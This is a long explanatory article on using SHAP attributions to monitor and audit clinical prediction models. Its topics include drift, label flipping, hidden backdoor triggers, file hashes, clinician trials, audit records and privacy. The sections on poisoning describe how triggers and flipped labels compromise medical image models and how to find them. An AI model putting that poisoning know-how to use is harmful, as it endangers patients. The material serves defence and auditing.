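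Duckworth and colleagues trained a gradient-boosted tree model to predict at triage whether a patient would be admitted. They used data from 82,402 adult visits to Southampton General Hospital in England between April 2019 and April 2020. The training set had 40,309 visits, and they tested the model on 37,367 later visits before the pandemic and 4,726 during it. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it.

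For each visit, they divided the size of each attribution by the total for all inputs, which gives an input's share of the model's reasoning:

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}$$

For the sepsis patient, lactate's share is 61%. Using shares prevents a general rise in predicted risk from making every input look more important. But an input's share can grow just because other inputs matter less. If age's attribution fell to zero, lactate's share would rise to 77% even though lactate's attribution hadn't changed.

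Duckworth and colleagues averaged the shares over all visits each week. Around the first lockdown, breathing rate, manner of arrival and the detailed triage category became more important, while general descriptions of the complaint and the number of existing illnesses became less important. In early March 2020, patients and procedures were already changing, but the AUROC had not yet fallen detectably.

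Some of the changes came from record-keeping. The hospital initially had no category for COVID-19, so staff used vague labels such as "unwell adult" for the complaint and put specific symptoms in the triage category. When the hospital later added one, a model trained before the pandemic could only treat it as missing.

The study shows that attributions can reveal a major disruption, but not that they would reveal it earlier than simpler checks. The share of visits with recorded vital signs also rose sharply, and the hospital could have charted that without SHAP. The importance of breathing rate also rose in December 2019, possibly because of flu, so a hospital would need to allow for seasonal patterns.

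Duckworth and colleagues argue that a fall in performance without a significant change in attributions indicates concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. They acknowledge that their method can't formally detect it. For example, a new treatment that halves deaths among patients with high lactate would leave the inputs, predictions and attributions unchanged. The model would then overestimate these patients' risk, which could be detected only from their outcomes.

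Later monitoring studies have often combined methods or omitted attributions. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covered 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Its monitoring pipeline detected shifts without using outcomes, and found significant changes in patient characteristics, admission sources and important laboratory tests. Retraining in response to detected drift improved model performance during the pandemic.

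*FMMO* (2026) combines TreeSHAP with a detector that learns how inputs vary together by compressing and reconstructing them. Suppose rooms 6 and 13 are equally busy and have equal and opposite effects on predicted duration. Swapping their labels might barely change the average size of either room's attribution, but the model would receive records of heart operations in a room that never hosts them. A detector that examines combinations of inputs could flag those records. *FMMO* adds a simpler model of the whole system because attributions for individual predictions may miss patterns across the population.

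*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) uses Shapley values to show how much each input's shift changed a model's predictions. It pairs new records with similar ones from before a known shift, then switches inputs from their old values to their new ones in different combinations. In the Clalit case, this could have helped staff judge whether the new test kit affected the model's predictions.

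Attributions may add little to detection itself. *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models*, a study of port surveillance, concludes that they required more computation and did not directly improve the precision of drift detection, but helped explain what had changed. Hospitals can therefore start by charting missing values, input distributions and predicted risks, which takes less computation, then use attributions to decide which shifts deserve attention.

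### Flipped labels in training data

In a label-flipping attack, someone changes the labels of training records but not the records themselves, for example by labeling pneumonia X-rays as normal. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that unusual test errors may reveal the attack, but only after the developer has spent resources on training.

Shapley values can help find flipped labels if the players are training records instead of inputs. The total to divide is the model's performance on a separate validation set. In an invented example, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. Record A or B alone raises it to 0.70, and both together raise it to 0.80. Record C has a flipped label and lowers accuracy by 0.10 whenever it joins. C's Shapley value is −0.10, while A and B each get 0.15, so a reviewer would check C first.

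*Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value* applied this approach to pneumonia detection in ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Radiologists reviewed 300 of the images, and the study found that low values pointed to wrong labels and poor image quality. Eight images cut off part of the lung, and six of these had negative values, whether or not their labels were correct.

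The study looked for existing mistakes, not labels that an attacker had flipped. In a random sample of 100 training images, 20 had the wrong label, so a low value is weak evidence of tampering. The values also depend on how common each diagnosis is. The 100 most valuable images were all labelled as pneumonia, probably because only about one image in ten overall had that label.

The validation set must itself be reliable. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found that adding noise to the validation set pushed the values of training records towards zero, which would make harmful records harder to pick out. If an attacker who flips training labels also mislabels the validation images, the flipped labels could appear helpful.

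### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that makes a poisoned model give the attacker's chosen answer. The model behaves normally when the pattern is absent, so ordinary tests may miss the problem. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites studies in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough to compromise a model, whatever the size of the training set. Its hypothetical example is an insider who adds 250 poisoned images to a collection of a million.

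*Explainability Matters* (2021) used Grad-CAM, not SHAP, to test whether heat maps could locate a trigger on chest X-rays. When the X-ray contained the trigger, the map shifted towards the breastbone, where the trigger was. Maps from a middle layer of the network located the trigger more precisely than maps from the last convolutional layer, perhaps because it was a simple visual pattern.

That result makes it plausible that SHAP could also help, but it isn't a test of SHAP. The comparison was also easier than a real investigation, because the researchers had the same X-rays with and without the trigger. An auditor who sees only the altered X-ray may not recognise the model's attention to the breastbone as suspicious.

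Heat maps can also miss part of a trigger. In tests on non-medical images, *What Do You See?* (2020) found that one gradient-based method highlighted only the edges of larger triggers in one type of network. Even after the researchers tried to repair the highlighted region, enough of the trigger sometimes remained to cause the wrong classification. A highlighted region can therefore help reviewers decide where to look first, but removing it doesn't prove that the image is safe.

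Other methods search for a trigger without an example of one. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) looks for the smallest pattern that makes a model choose each class. An unusually small pattern for one class suggests that the model may have learned a shortcut to it. But the search produced abnormally large patterns for some classes, which led to false alarms. Clinical models with only two classes are also a problem, because two pattern sizes are too few to tell whether one is unusual.

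### Comparing a new model with the approved one

When a hospital approves a model, it can save the model's predictions and SHAP attributions for a fixed reference set of patients. It can then run any later version on the same patients with the same background sample and SHAP settings. If the SHAP method is exact and the supplier claims that the model hasn't changed, any difference beyond rounding needs an explanation.

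Attributions vary between refits even without a fault, so the hospital can compare a retrained model's attributions with the range across several approved refits. *Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* describes a system that stores attributions with each model version and holds back a new version if an input's attribution changes by more than 0.05. A hospital shouldn't copy that limit, because a change of 0.05 in a probability is not equivalent to a change of 0.05 in log-odds. The comparison should also include individual patients, because opposite changes in two patients can cancel out in an average.

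Comparing a model's SHAP attributions with those of the approved version can miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the reference set. Suppose a poisoned model behaves exactly like the approved one unless a small white square appears in a corner of the X-ray. If no reference or background image has the square, both models make the same predictions on every input that interventional SHAP uses, so their attributions are identical.

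Adding more ordinary patients to the reference set helps only if the trigger occurs naturally, which an artificial mark may never do. If the trigger is a combination of laboratory values found in one patient in 10,000, a reference set of 2,000 random patients has an 82% chance of containing no example.

Monitoring the loss may also miss a rarely used trigger. If the trigger adds 0.5 to an input's share of the loss for two patients out of 1,000, the monthly average rises by only 0.001, which would be a third of a standard deviation on the lactate chart.

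### File hashes, signed data and access logs

The hash check for X-rays also works on a model file, and it detects changes more directly than comparing attributions does. The hospital computes the hash at approval and again whenever the server loads the file. Unlike attributions, the hash reveals even a change that would affect no patient in the reference set. The hospital should sign the approved hash or store it separately, so that someone who replaces the file can't just replace the hash too. The check must also cover the code that prepares the inputs, because swapping two room labels there doesn't change the model file.

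Signatures can protect training records just as they protect scans and laboratory results. Access logs show which accounts opened or changed a file, if the people under investigation can't edit the logs. However, the logs don't show who used a stolen password, and an authorised employee can do harm while leaving an entry that looks ordinary.

| Fault | File hash | Signed data | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
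| Supplier replaces the approved model file | Yes | No | If behaviour changes on the reference set |
| Someone changes lactate results after signing | No | Yes | If the average shifts enough |
| Contributor mislabels images before signing them | No | No | Sometimes |
| Approved model contains a hidden trigger | No | No | Perhaps, on an image with the trigger |
| New treatment changes outcomes | No | No | Through the loss, once outcomes arrive |

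Hashes and signatures can't show that the approved data were sound, because a contributor may have poisoned the images before signing them. The hospital or developer therefore also needs to check labels before training. In the hypothetical collection with 250 poisoned images in a million, re-reading 300 at random would give only a 7% chance of finding at least one. Sampling each contributor separately works better. If all 250 came from someone who supplied 2,500 images, re-reading 30 of that person's images would give a 96% chance, assuming the radiologist can recognise the wrong labels.

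## What clinicians can judge from an attribution

Signatures, file hashes and audits protect a prediction before it reaches the ward, where the doctor sees only the predicted risk and perhaps a chart of its attributions. There is little experimental evidence that the chart helps doctors catch errors that the earlier checks missed. Explanations have often made clinicians more confident without making them measurably more accurate, and a trial with 457 clinicians found no clear benefit from explaining a faulty model.

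### Trust, acceptance, accuracy and error detection

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse.

| Outcome | Meaning | How to measure it for the sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | How far clinicians say they would rely on the model | A questionnaire |
| Acceptance | How far they move towards its advice | Their own risk estimates before and after seeing the prediction |
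| Accuracy | How often their final decisions are right | A comparison with which patients had sepsis |
| Error detection | How often they reject wrong predictions while accepting right ones | A mixture of right predictions and known errors |

A doctor who first puts the risk at 0.20, sees the model's 0.52 and settles on 0.36 has moved halfway to the model's estimate, so acceptance is 0.5. The value of that shift depends on whether 0.52 was a better estimate than 0.20.

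Two doctors can have similar overall accuracy but catch very different numbers of a model's errors. Suppose the model is right for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor who accepts every prediction is right 90 times and catches none of the ten errors. Another doctor rejects eight of the errors and five of the correct predictions. If each rejection reverses the decision, this doctor is right 93 times, only three more than the first.

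High trust is the easiest result to obtain from clinicians. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports on heartbeats increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. They rated statements about the reports but weren't asked to identify wrong predictions. The cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also liked SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most. But a wrong prediction can also rest mainly on NT-proBNP, so a chart that matches a clinician's expectations is weak evidence that the prediction is right. Eshkiki and colleagues also found that only 44% of the biomedical papers they reviewed proposed any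 validation with people.

### One prediction at the bedside

Suppose the ward's display gives the sepsis patient's predicted risk as 0.52, compared with an average of 0.10, and shows this table.

| Input | Value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 4.0 mmol/L at 06:10 | +0.255 |
| Age | 74 | +0.090 |
| Heart rate | 118 at 07:00 | +0.075 |

A clinician at the bedside can check several things:

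- **Is the lactate value right?** The laboratory report and the label on the sample should agree with the display, and a second sample can settle any doubt.
- **Is there another reason for it?** A recent seizure or an adrenaline infusion can raise lactate without any infection.
- **Is the heart rate current?** The monitor shows whether it is still 118.
- **What does the model not know?** It has no input for medication, so it can't allow for a beta blocker that keeps the heart rate down.

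Other questions have no answer at the bedside:

- **Is +0.255 the correct weight for lactate?** No examination or blood test measures this.
- **Is 0.52 the right risk?** This patient either has sepsis or doesn't. Only the outcomes of many patients with similar predictions can show whether about 52% of them have it.
- **Did the approved model produce the chart?** The chart would look the same if someone had replaced the model file with one that gives these numbers.

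For the first list, the attributions can show which value to start with, since an error in lactate would probably matter more than one in heart rate. They don't show how to correct the prediction. If the lactate result belongs to another patient, staff can't subtract 0.255 from 0.52. They need to enter the correct value and run the model again.

Clinicians can also judge whether an input should raise or lower the risk, but many incorrect attributions would pass that check. For example, a chart that gave lactate 0.155 and age 0.190 would look just as reasonable.

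### A false value with a coherent explanation

Suppose someone changes a patient's lactate from 4.0 to 1.2 before it reaches the model. The new predicted risk might be 0.14, with attributions of −0.05 for lactate, +0.05 for age and +0.04 for heart rate. These attributions and the average of 0.10 add up to the predicted risk. The attributions also make clinical sense, because the patient is old and has a fast heart rate, but the altered lactate is reassuring.

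A clinician who looks only at the chart has no reason to doubt it. The evidence of tampering is in the laboratory's own system, which still holds the 4.0, and in the patient, who may look much sicker than one would expect at a risk of 0.14.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested a similar situation outside medicine. They trained a model to forecast a household's weekly electricity use from earlier weeks, then made the earlier values too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. They recalculated the predictions and SHAP values and used a language model to write explanations of the results. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then judged whether each forecast was reliable. They always received the inputs and SHAP values, and in some tests they also received the written explanation.

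| Inputs | Correct judgements without written explanation | Correct judgements with written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Altered | 30.0% | 15.0% |

When given the text, the judges called more forecasts reliable, whether or not the inputs were genuine. Their results improved slightly on genuine data, but they detected altered data half as often. Doctors might react differently, and newer language models might notice more. But the same mechanism applies in a hospital, where a fluent paragraph about a "reassuring lactate" would describe an altered record accurately and make it sound normal.

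### Accuracy with and without explanations

To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers have to compare it with the prediction alone. Three studies of medical images allow this.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with and without SmoothGrad maps. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound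 images. Their model's explanations compared parts of the image with images from its training data.

| Participants | Measure | No model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, standard model | Accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Sonographers and registrar | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

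In all three studies, the prediction helped more than the explanation. The extra gain from the explanation was not statistically significant for the neurosurgeons or the ultrasound participants. The ultrasound participants saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of their improvement.

Individual results varied widely around the average. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants made larger errors with explanations than without. Nicolson and colleagues found no factor known beforehand, such as experience, that predicted who would benefit. Confidence rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but trust in the model did not change significantly.

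None of these studies used SHAP, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) did. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. One of the five data sets concerned maternal health, and the others concerned finance or income. Each participant saw some cases without an explanation and others with one of eight versions of Shapley values, in random order. The display stayed the same, so only the content of the explanation varied.

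No version reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds with no explanation. The interventional version, which suits most audits, had the lowest figure, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, so it's unclear from this study whether it did harm. Confidence increased more clearly. Conditional Shapley values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by a factor of 1.58, but the interventional version raised them by a factor of only 1.11, which could be chance.

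The same study also tested whether common computational scores could predict how people would respond. The scores measured properties such as how much the attributions changed when the input changed slightly, or how many inputs the attribution was spread across. None of them was associated with greater clarity or confidence. A hospital can use stability tests to check the calculation, but they are no substitute for testing the chart with the people who will read it.

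*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable clinical result. The system recommends an insulin dose and explains it with a method related to Shapley values that also shows interactions. Junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately with the system, while senior clinicians' accuracy changed little. Both groups became more confident. Because the system shows a recommended dose as well as an explanation, comparing clinicians with and without it measures the combined effect of the two.

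He and colleagues added penalties to the calculation of explanations so that they would follow medical guidelines, and experts then rated more of them as correct. But the penalties change only the explanations, not the dosing model. If the model responded to a blood glucose reading in the wrong direction, the penalties could push the explanation towards the right direction and hide the fault.

### Noticing a wrong prediction

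Jabbour and colleagues tested error detection most directly, by including models they had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's university news article about the trial, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes one of these models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so clinicians had a visible clue to the bias.

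The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference in favour of the heat maps was 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. But even a 7.2-point benefit would leave more than a third of the loss in accuracy. Each clinician in the trial saw only three biased predictions, whereas an auditor can compare hundreds of heat maps and notice that they repeatedly highlight the bones.

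In a simulated intensive care ward, physicians caught most of the unsafe recommendations they were shown. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 2025) asked 38 physicians to choose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each physician saw four safe and two unsafe recommendations, all written by the researchers, along with four kinds of explanation, including a ranked list of the five most important inputs.

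The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% when it includes cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion. These rates are encouraging, but the unsafe doses were extreme, and a subtler error would be harder to spot. One recommendation in three was unsafe. If only one in 100 were, physicians stopping recommendations at the same rates would stop about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one. Some of those refusals could be reasonable, because the best doses for sepsis remain uncertain.

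The explanations probably did little to help the physicians detect unsafe recommendations. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look more at the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, the physicians' usefulness ratings for the explanations did not match how much they had looked at them. Every physician saw explanations, so the study can't show how many unsafe doses they would have stopped without them.

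The fraud study supports the same conclusion. With each additional unit of error in the model's score, the reviewers' odds of a correct decision fell by 81%, while their odds of a higher confidence rating fell by only 20%. Cases that confuse a model may also be hard for people, so the model didn't necessarily cause all of these mistakes. But the reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

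Some evidence favours explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, describes a clinician study that varied whether the advice was correct. Explanations improved overall performance, which included accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The review also lists that study among three in which clinicians sometimes relied on the system too much or looked for confirmation of what they already believed. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic syndromes, wrong predictions lowered confidence by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without, but the uncertainty was large.

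### Can an explanation justify one decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations cannot justify individual decisions in health care. An explanation may show what influenced a model's output, but the clinician still has to decide whether that was a good reason for this patient. Babic and colleagues made a related argument in *Science* the same year. They used the term "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, because an explanation added afterwards can give people the false impression that they understand the model better.

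Exact methods such as TreeSHAP answer the complaint that explanations are only approximations of how a model behaves. The main argument still applies, because a doctor can't tell from an exact +0.255 for lactate whether lactate should count for that much. To justify acting on a predicted risk of 0.52, a hospital needs to know how often such predictions have been right, among its own patients and elsewhere. Validation can show this without any explanation.

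Even if explanations can't justify a decision, the evidence supports their use by developers and auditors to find faults and correct data. SHAP highlighted the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays and the discharge plans in surgical notes, and the researchers then confirmed that the models used them. But the researchers could compare many patients, edit an image or retrain a model. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes can do none of this, and the clinicians who saw heat maps of irrelevant bones did little better than those who didn't.

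Correcting data is the more promising use at the bedside, since the doctor can check whether a lactate result is real. None of the studies above tested whether SHAP helps with this. A suitable trial would replace the leading input with a false value in some records and randomly assign clinicians to one of three displays: the prediction alone, the prediction with the input values, or the prediction with the input values and attributions. The second group is needed because the values alone might reveal the error. To distinguish between detection rates of 60% and 50%, the trial would need about 390 altered records in each group, and more if each clinician reviewed several. It should also measure how often clinicians wrongly question genuine values.

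### What to display, and when to display nothing

Until such a trial exists, the hospital should prioritize information that clinicians can check. The display should show each important value with its units, measurement time and normal range, which a participant in the cardiovascular interviews requested. It should also mark any value that the software filled in because the result was missing.

| Situation | Predicted risk | Input values | Attributions |
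|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians can check the leading inputs, and a local test found the chart helpful | Show | Show | Show |
| The hospital hasn't tested the chart with clinicians | Show | Show | Keep for auditors |
| The leading input changes when the calculation is repeated | Show | Show | Keep for auditors |
| The model reads X-rays, and a heat map hasn't improved error detection | Show | Show the X-ray | Keep for auditors |
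| A value has failed a signature or range check | Withhold | Show, marked as unverified | Withhold |

The table assumes that the hospital has already validated the predictions. In the last row, staff need to resolve the failed check before running the model again, because an explanation could make the false value seem more believable. Lukassen and colleagues recommend keeping warnings about unusual inputs separate from the written explanation, preferably above it.

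If the hospital shows attributions, it should label them as contributions to the model's prediction, not causes of the illness, and state the comparison group. Rounding +0.255 to +0.26 avoids suggesting more precision than the calculation has. For patients whose condition changes by the hour, a trend may be easier to follow than a single bar chart. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, clinicians compared three displays for predicting intubation and found a heat map of SHAP values over time the most useful. This result only shows what clinicians prefer, so the hospital should still test whether the display helps clinicians find errors.

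A button beside each value could let clinicians report it as wrong. The report should go to the staff who maintain the data feed, since they can check the original result and rerun the prediction. If they record which reports were correct, the hospital will learn how often its clinicians catch bad data, and whether adding attributions to the display changes that.

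## Keeping the audit independent, recorded and lawful

If a hospital keeps attributions for its auditors, someone outside the project must be able to check them. A supplier may dispute a finding, or a regulator may ask two years later why the hospital kept using the model. The auditor then has to show which model produced the attributions, for which patients and by what method.

### What the auditor has to control

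A party that controls the model or the SHAP computation can make the attributions misleading. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge this weakness in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. The auditor should therefore control five things.

1. The model version. The supplier may submit a different version from the one running on the ward. To check, the auditor picks 500 live predictions at random from the hospital's log and runs the saved inputs through the audited copy. All 500 results should match, apart from rounding. If another version had given different results for just 1% of patients, the chance of finding at least one mismatch would be above 99%.
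2. The patients. The auditor draws them from the hospital's records and doesn't tell the supplier which ones until the results are final.
3. The background sample. The auditor draws this too, from a period with verified data.
4. The code. The auditor installs the SHAP software independently and runs it on a computer that the supplier can't reach.
5. The raw outputs. The auditor keeps the prediction for every combination of inputs as well as the finished chart.

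How much of this is possible depends on the access that the supplier grants.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Charts from the supplier | Compare them with clinical expectation | The model, patients, settings and calculation |
| Queries to the supplier's server | Choose the patients and run KernelSHAP | Which version answers |
| A copy of the model file | Run TreeSHAP and compare the copy with live predictions | How the supplier trained the model |
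| The file, training code and training data | Refit the model without a suspected input | Whether the training records are genuine |

Queries can also be slow. For a model with 20 inputs, KernelSHAP with 2,000 combinations and 100 background patients needs about 200,000 predictions per patient. At 50 predictions a second, that takes more than an hour for one patient and about 46 days for 1,000. A hospital should ask for a copy of the model file in its purchase contract, because it has less bargaining power after paying. The contract should also let the auditor report an unfavourable result without the supplier's approval.

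Even with full access, the auditor needs the earlier tests that change an input or compare predictions with outcomes, because a misleading SHAP calculation can't affect their results. If a hospital's stamp on an X-ray has an attribution near zero, but covering the stamp halves the predicted risk, the auditor should trust the covering test and find out what is wrong with the attribution. These tests still depend on having the right model, so the comparison with live predictions should come first.

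### A record that another team can reproduce

The audit record begins with the settings the auditor fixed in advance, followed by what the auditor ran, the results and any departures from the plan. This invented entry covers the sepsis patient with a predicted risk of 0.52.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model rely on lactate for this patient? A fall in risk of less than 0.05 when lactate is replaced would count against it. |
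| Model | Version 2.3, copied from the ward server on 14 September 2026. The hospital's legal office holds the file hash. |
| Match with live use | 500 of 500 logged predictions reproduced to four decimal places |
| Patient | Study number 0147: lactate 4.0 mmol/L at 06:10, age 74, heart rate 118 at 07:00 |
| Output explained | Probability of sepsis, 0.52, predicted at 07:05 |
| Background sample | 200 ward patients from March 2026, drawn with seed 31; records saved in the secure archive |
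| Method | Interventional Shapley values from all eight combinations; script and software versions saved with the entry |
| Raw output | None 0.10; lactate 0.30; age 0.15; heart rate 0.14; lactate and age 0.40; lactate and heart rate 0.38; age and heart rate 0.20; all three 0.52 |
| Attributions | Lactate +0.255, age +0.090, heart rate +0.075 |
| Smallest difference that counts | 0.02, from redrawing the background in a pilot. Age and heart rate are therefore tied. |
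| Test without attributions | A second analyst, using separate code, replaced lactate with values from 200 other patients. The average risk fell from 0.52 to 0.21. |
| Changes to the plan | The plan specified February for the background. The auditor used March because February's lactate feed had a two-day gap. |
| Finding | The model relies on lactate for this patient. The audit did not test whether it gives lactate the right weight. |
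| Auditors | Two hospital analysts with no financial tie to the supplier |

Another team can recompute the three attributions from the eight raw predictions with a calculator. To check the predictions, the team needs the model file, the patient's record and the background sample. If the method uses random sampling, the team should get the same numbers with the same seed and software, and numbers that differ by no more than the recorded limit with a new seed.

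Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing scripts and fixed seeds. They also suggest repeating SHAP with several seeds or on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the data with replacement. A model would fail their test if its most influential inputs changed rank substantially. They give no cutoff for "substantially", so the auditor has to choose one beforehand and record it.

The audit record should include tests that found nothing. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether an alarming chart was the auditor's first attempt or the fiftieth. The hospital can publish the code, settings and summary results, but patients' records should stay in a secure system where an approved second team can work with them.

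### Explanation cards

An audit record is too long for a doctor who wants to understand one prediction. For that purpose, Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which combine an explanation with a check of how far it generalises and instructions for reading it. The provider, who has access to the model, must work out which conclusions are valid instead of leaving that to the doctor.

Their medical example uses a model that predicts heart disease from a public data set. Suppose a doctor sees that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor might conclude that other patients of about 43 have similar values, that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, or that predicted risk rises with age in general.

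All of these can be wrong. In a random forest that Günther and colleagues trained, patients of nearly the same age had SHAP values for age with opposite signs. In a boosted tree model, the SHAP values for age rose with age among one patient's neighbours, yet making that patient older lowered the prediction. Changing age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, but a plot of the SHAP values for age doesn't show those changes.

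The card tests for this using the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. It plots their SHAP values for age, then varies each patient's age while holding the other inputs fixed. For patient $i$, this gives the curve

$$c_i(a)=f(a,\,x_i^{\text{other}})-f(x_i)+\phi_{\text{age}}(x_i)$$

where $a$ is the new age and $x_i^{\text{other}}$ holds the patient's other inputs. The first two terms give the change in the prediction, and the last makes the curve pass through the patient's dot on the plot. Dotted lines mark the highest and lowest curves at each age.

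Suppose two neighbours are both 43 and have a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. Making the first ten years older raises the prediction by 0.20, so that curve reaches −0.02. Making the second ten years older lowers the prediction by 0.30, so that curve falls to −0.52. The dotted lines at 53 are then far apart, and the doctor can't tell from the plot whether ten more years would raise or lower the prediction.

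In the published example, the model classifies a patient as sick with a score of 0.565. The similar patients are men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, among other limits. The dotted lines for age are close together, so the card includes a note that the plot roughly reflects how age affects the prediction. The card also defines a positive score as "sick" but gives no probability. If the score is in log-odds, as is usual for boosted classifiers, it corresponds to a probability of about 64%, but a doctor could easily misread the score as 56.5%.

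Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are "informative" if they are stable enough among similar patients, but this is a weak guarantee. For a model that returns a probability $p$, the permitted changes in the attributions need only total less than $p$ or less than $1-p$. For the sepsis patient, a total of 0.50 would qualify, although similar patients could then have predicted risks anywhere from 0.02 to 1.

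The result on interactions is more useful. Suppose that, in a group of similar patients, each of $d$ attributions has a standard deviation of at most $s$ among patients with the same value of its input. Then a sum of separate curves, one for each input, reproduces the predictions for that group with a root-mean-square error of at most $ds$. With ten inputs and $s=0.01$, the error is at most 0.1. A provider can use this to choose a group of patients for whom the plots are reliable.

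Günther and colleagues haven't tested the cards with users and leave that to future work. The provider computes the card and writes its instructions, so an auditor should recompute a sample of cards from the model file.

### What explanations can disclose about patients

The dots on an explanation card show real patients' ages and SHAP values. In a small clinic, a staff member might recognise the only 29-year-old. To prevent this, the provider could plot only the curves, or could compute the card from a large sample that excludes the clinic's patients.

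Attributions can also reveal inputs that the display hides. In the linear model from the section on background samples, each millimole per litre of lactate adds 0.05 to the risk, and the average lactate of ward patients is 1.5. Anyone who knows those two numbers and sees an attribution of +0.125 can work out that the patient's lactate is 1.5 + 0.125/0.05 = 4.0. Yes/no inputs can be even easier to infer. If a model adds a fixed amount for HIV, the bar for HIV status is positive for patients who have it and negative for everyone else, so the bar reveals a patient's status even when the value is hidden.

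Working out a patient's inputs in this way is called feature inference. Luo, Jiang and Xiao showed in 2022 that it is also possible with more complex models and with Shapley values from commercial explanation services. Membership inference means working out whether someone's record was in the training data, which is sensitive if, for example, every training patient attended an addiction clinic. Shokri, Strobel and Zick found in 2021 that explanations based on a neural network's gradients can help with this. The risk for a particular hospital depends on its model, its data and who can ask for explanations, so neither result establishes it.

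In the master's thesis *Privacy Risks of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Healthcare*, Saaristo (2026) applied SHAP and two other methods to 1,000 synthetic patient records with unusual values planted in them. The explanations highlighted influential inputs and unusual patterns, which could make a rare patient easier to identify. Saaristo cautions that protecting privacy may make the models less accurate and more biased.

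A hospital can reduce the risk in several ways:

- **Restricted access.** Only staff treating the patient and named auditors can request an explanation, and the system logs each request.
- **Query limits.** A limit of 200 explanations a day would rarely affect a ward doctor, but it would take 500 days to collect 100,000 from one account. The hospital should also watch the total across accounts, because several people could pool their results.
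- **Coarser output.** If the display rounds +0.125 to +0.1, the lactate in the linear example could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5. The hospital can also show only the leading inputs, or words such as "raised the risk".

These controls would hinder an audit, which needs many exact values. The auditor should work on a separate copy of the model in a secure system, with full precision and no query limit.

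### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk AI systems, but they don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I, which includes medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage of patients. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* gives the original dates as 2 August 2027 for Annex I and 2 August 2026 for Annex III.

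| System | When the high-risk requirements start |
|---|---|
| Sepsis model that is a medical device and needs assessment by an outside body | 2 August 2028 |
| Triage software listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Low-risk device that its manufacturer may certify alone | Possibly never |
| System already on the market before its start date | Generally only after a significant change to its design |

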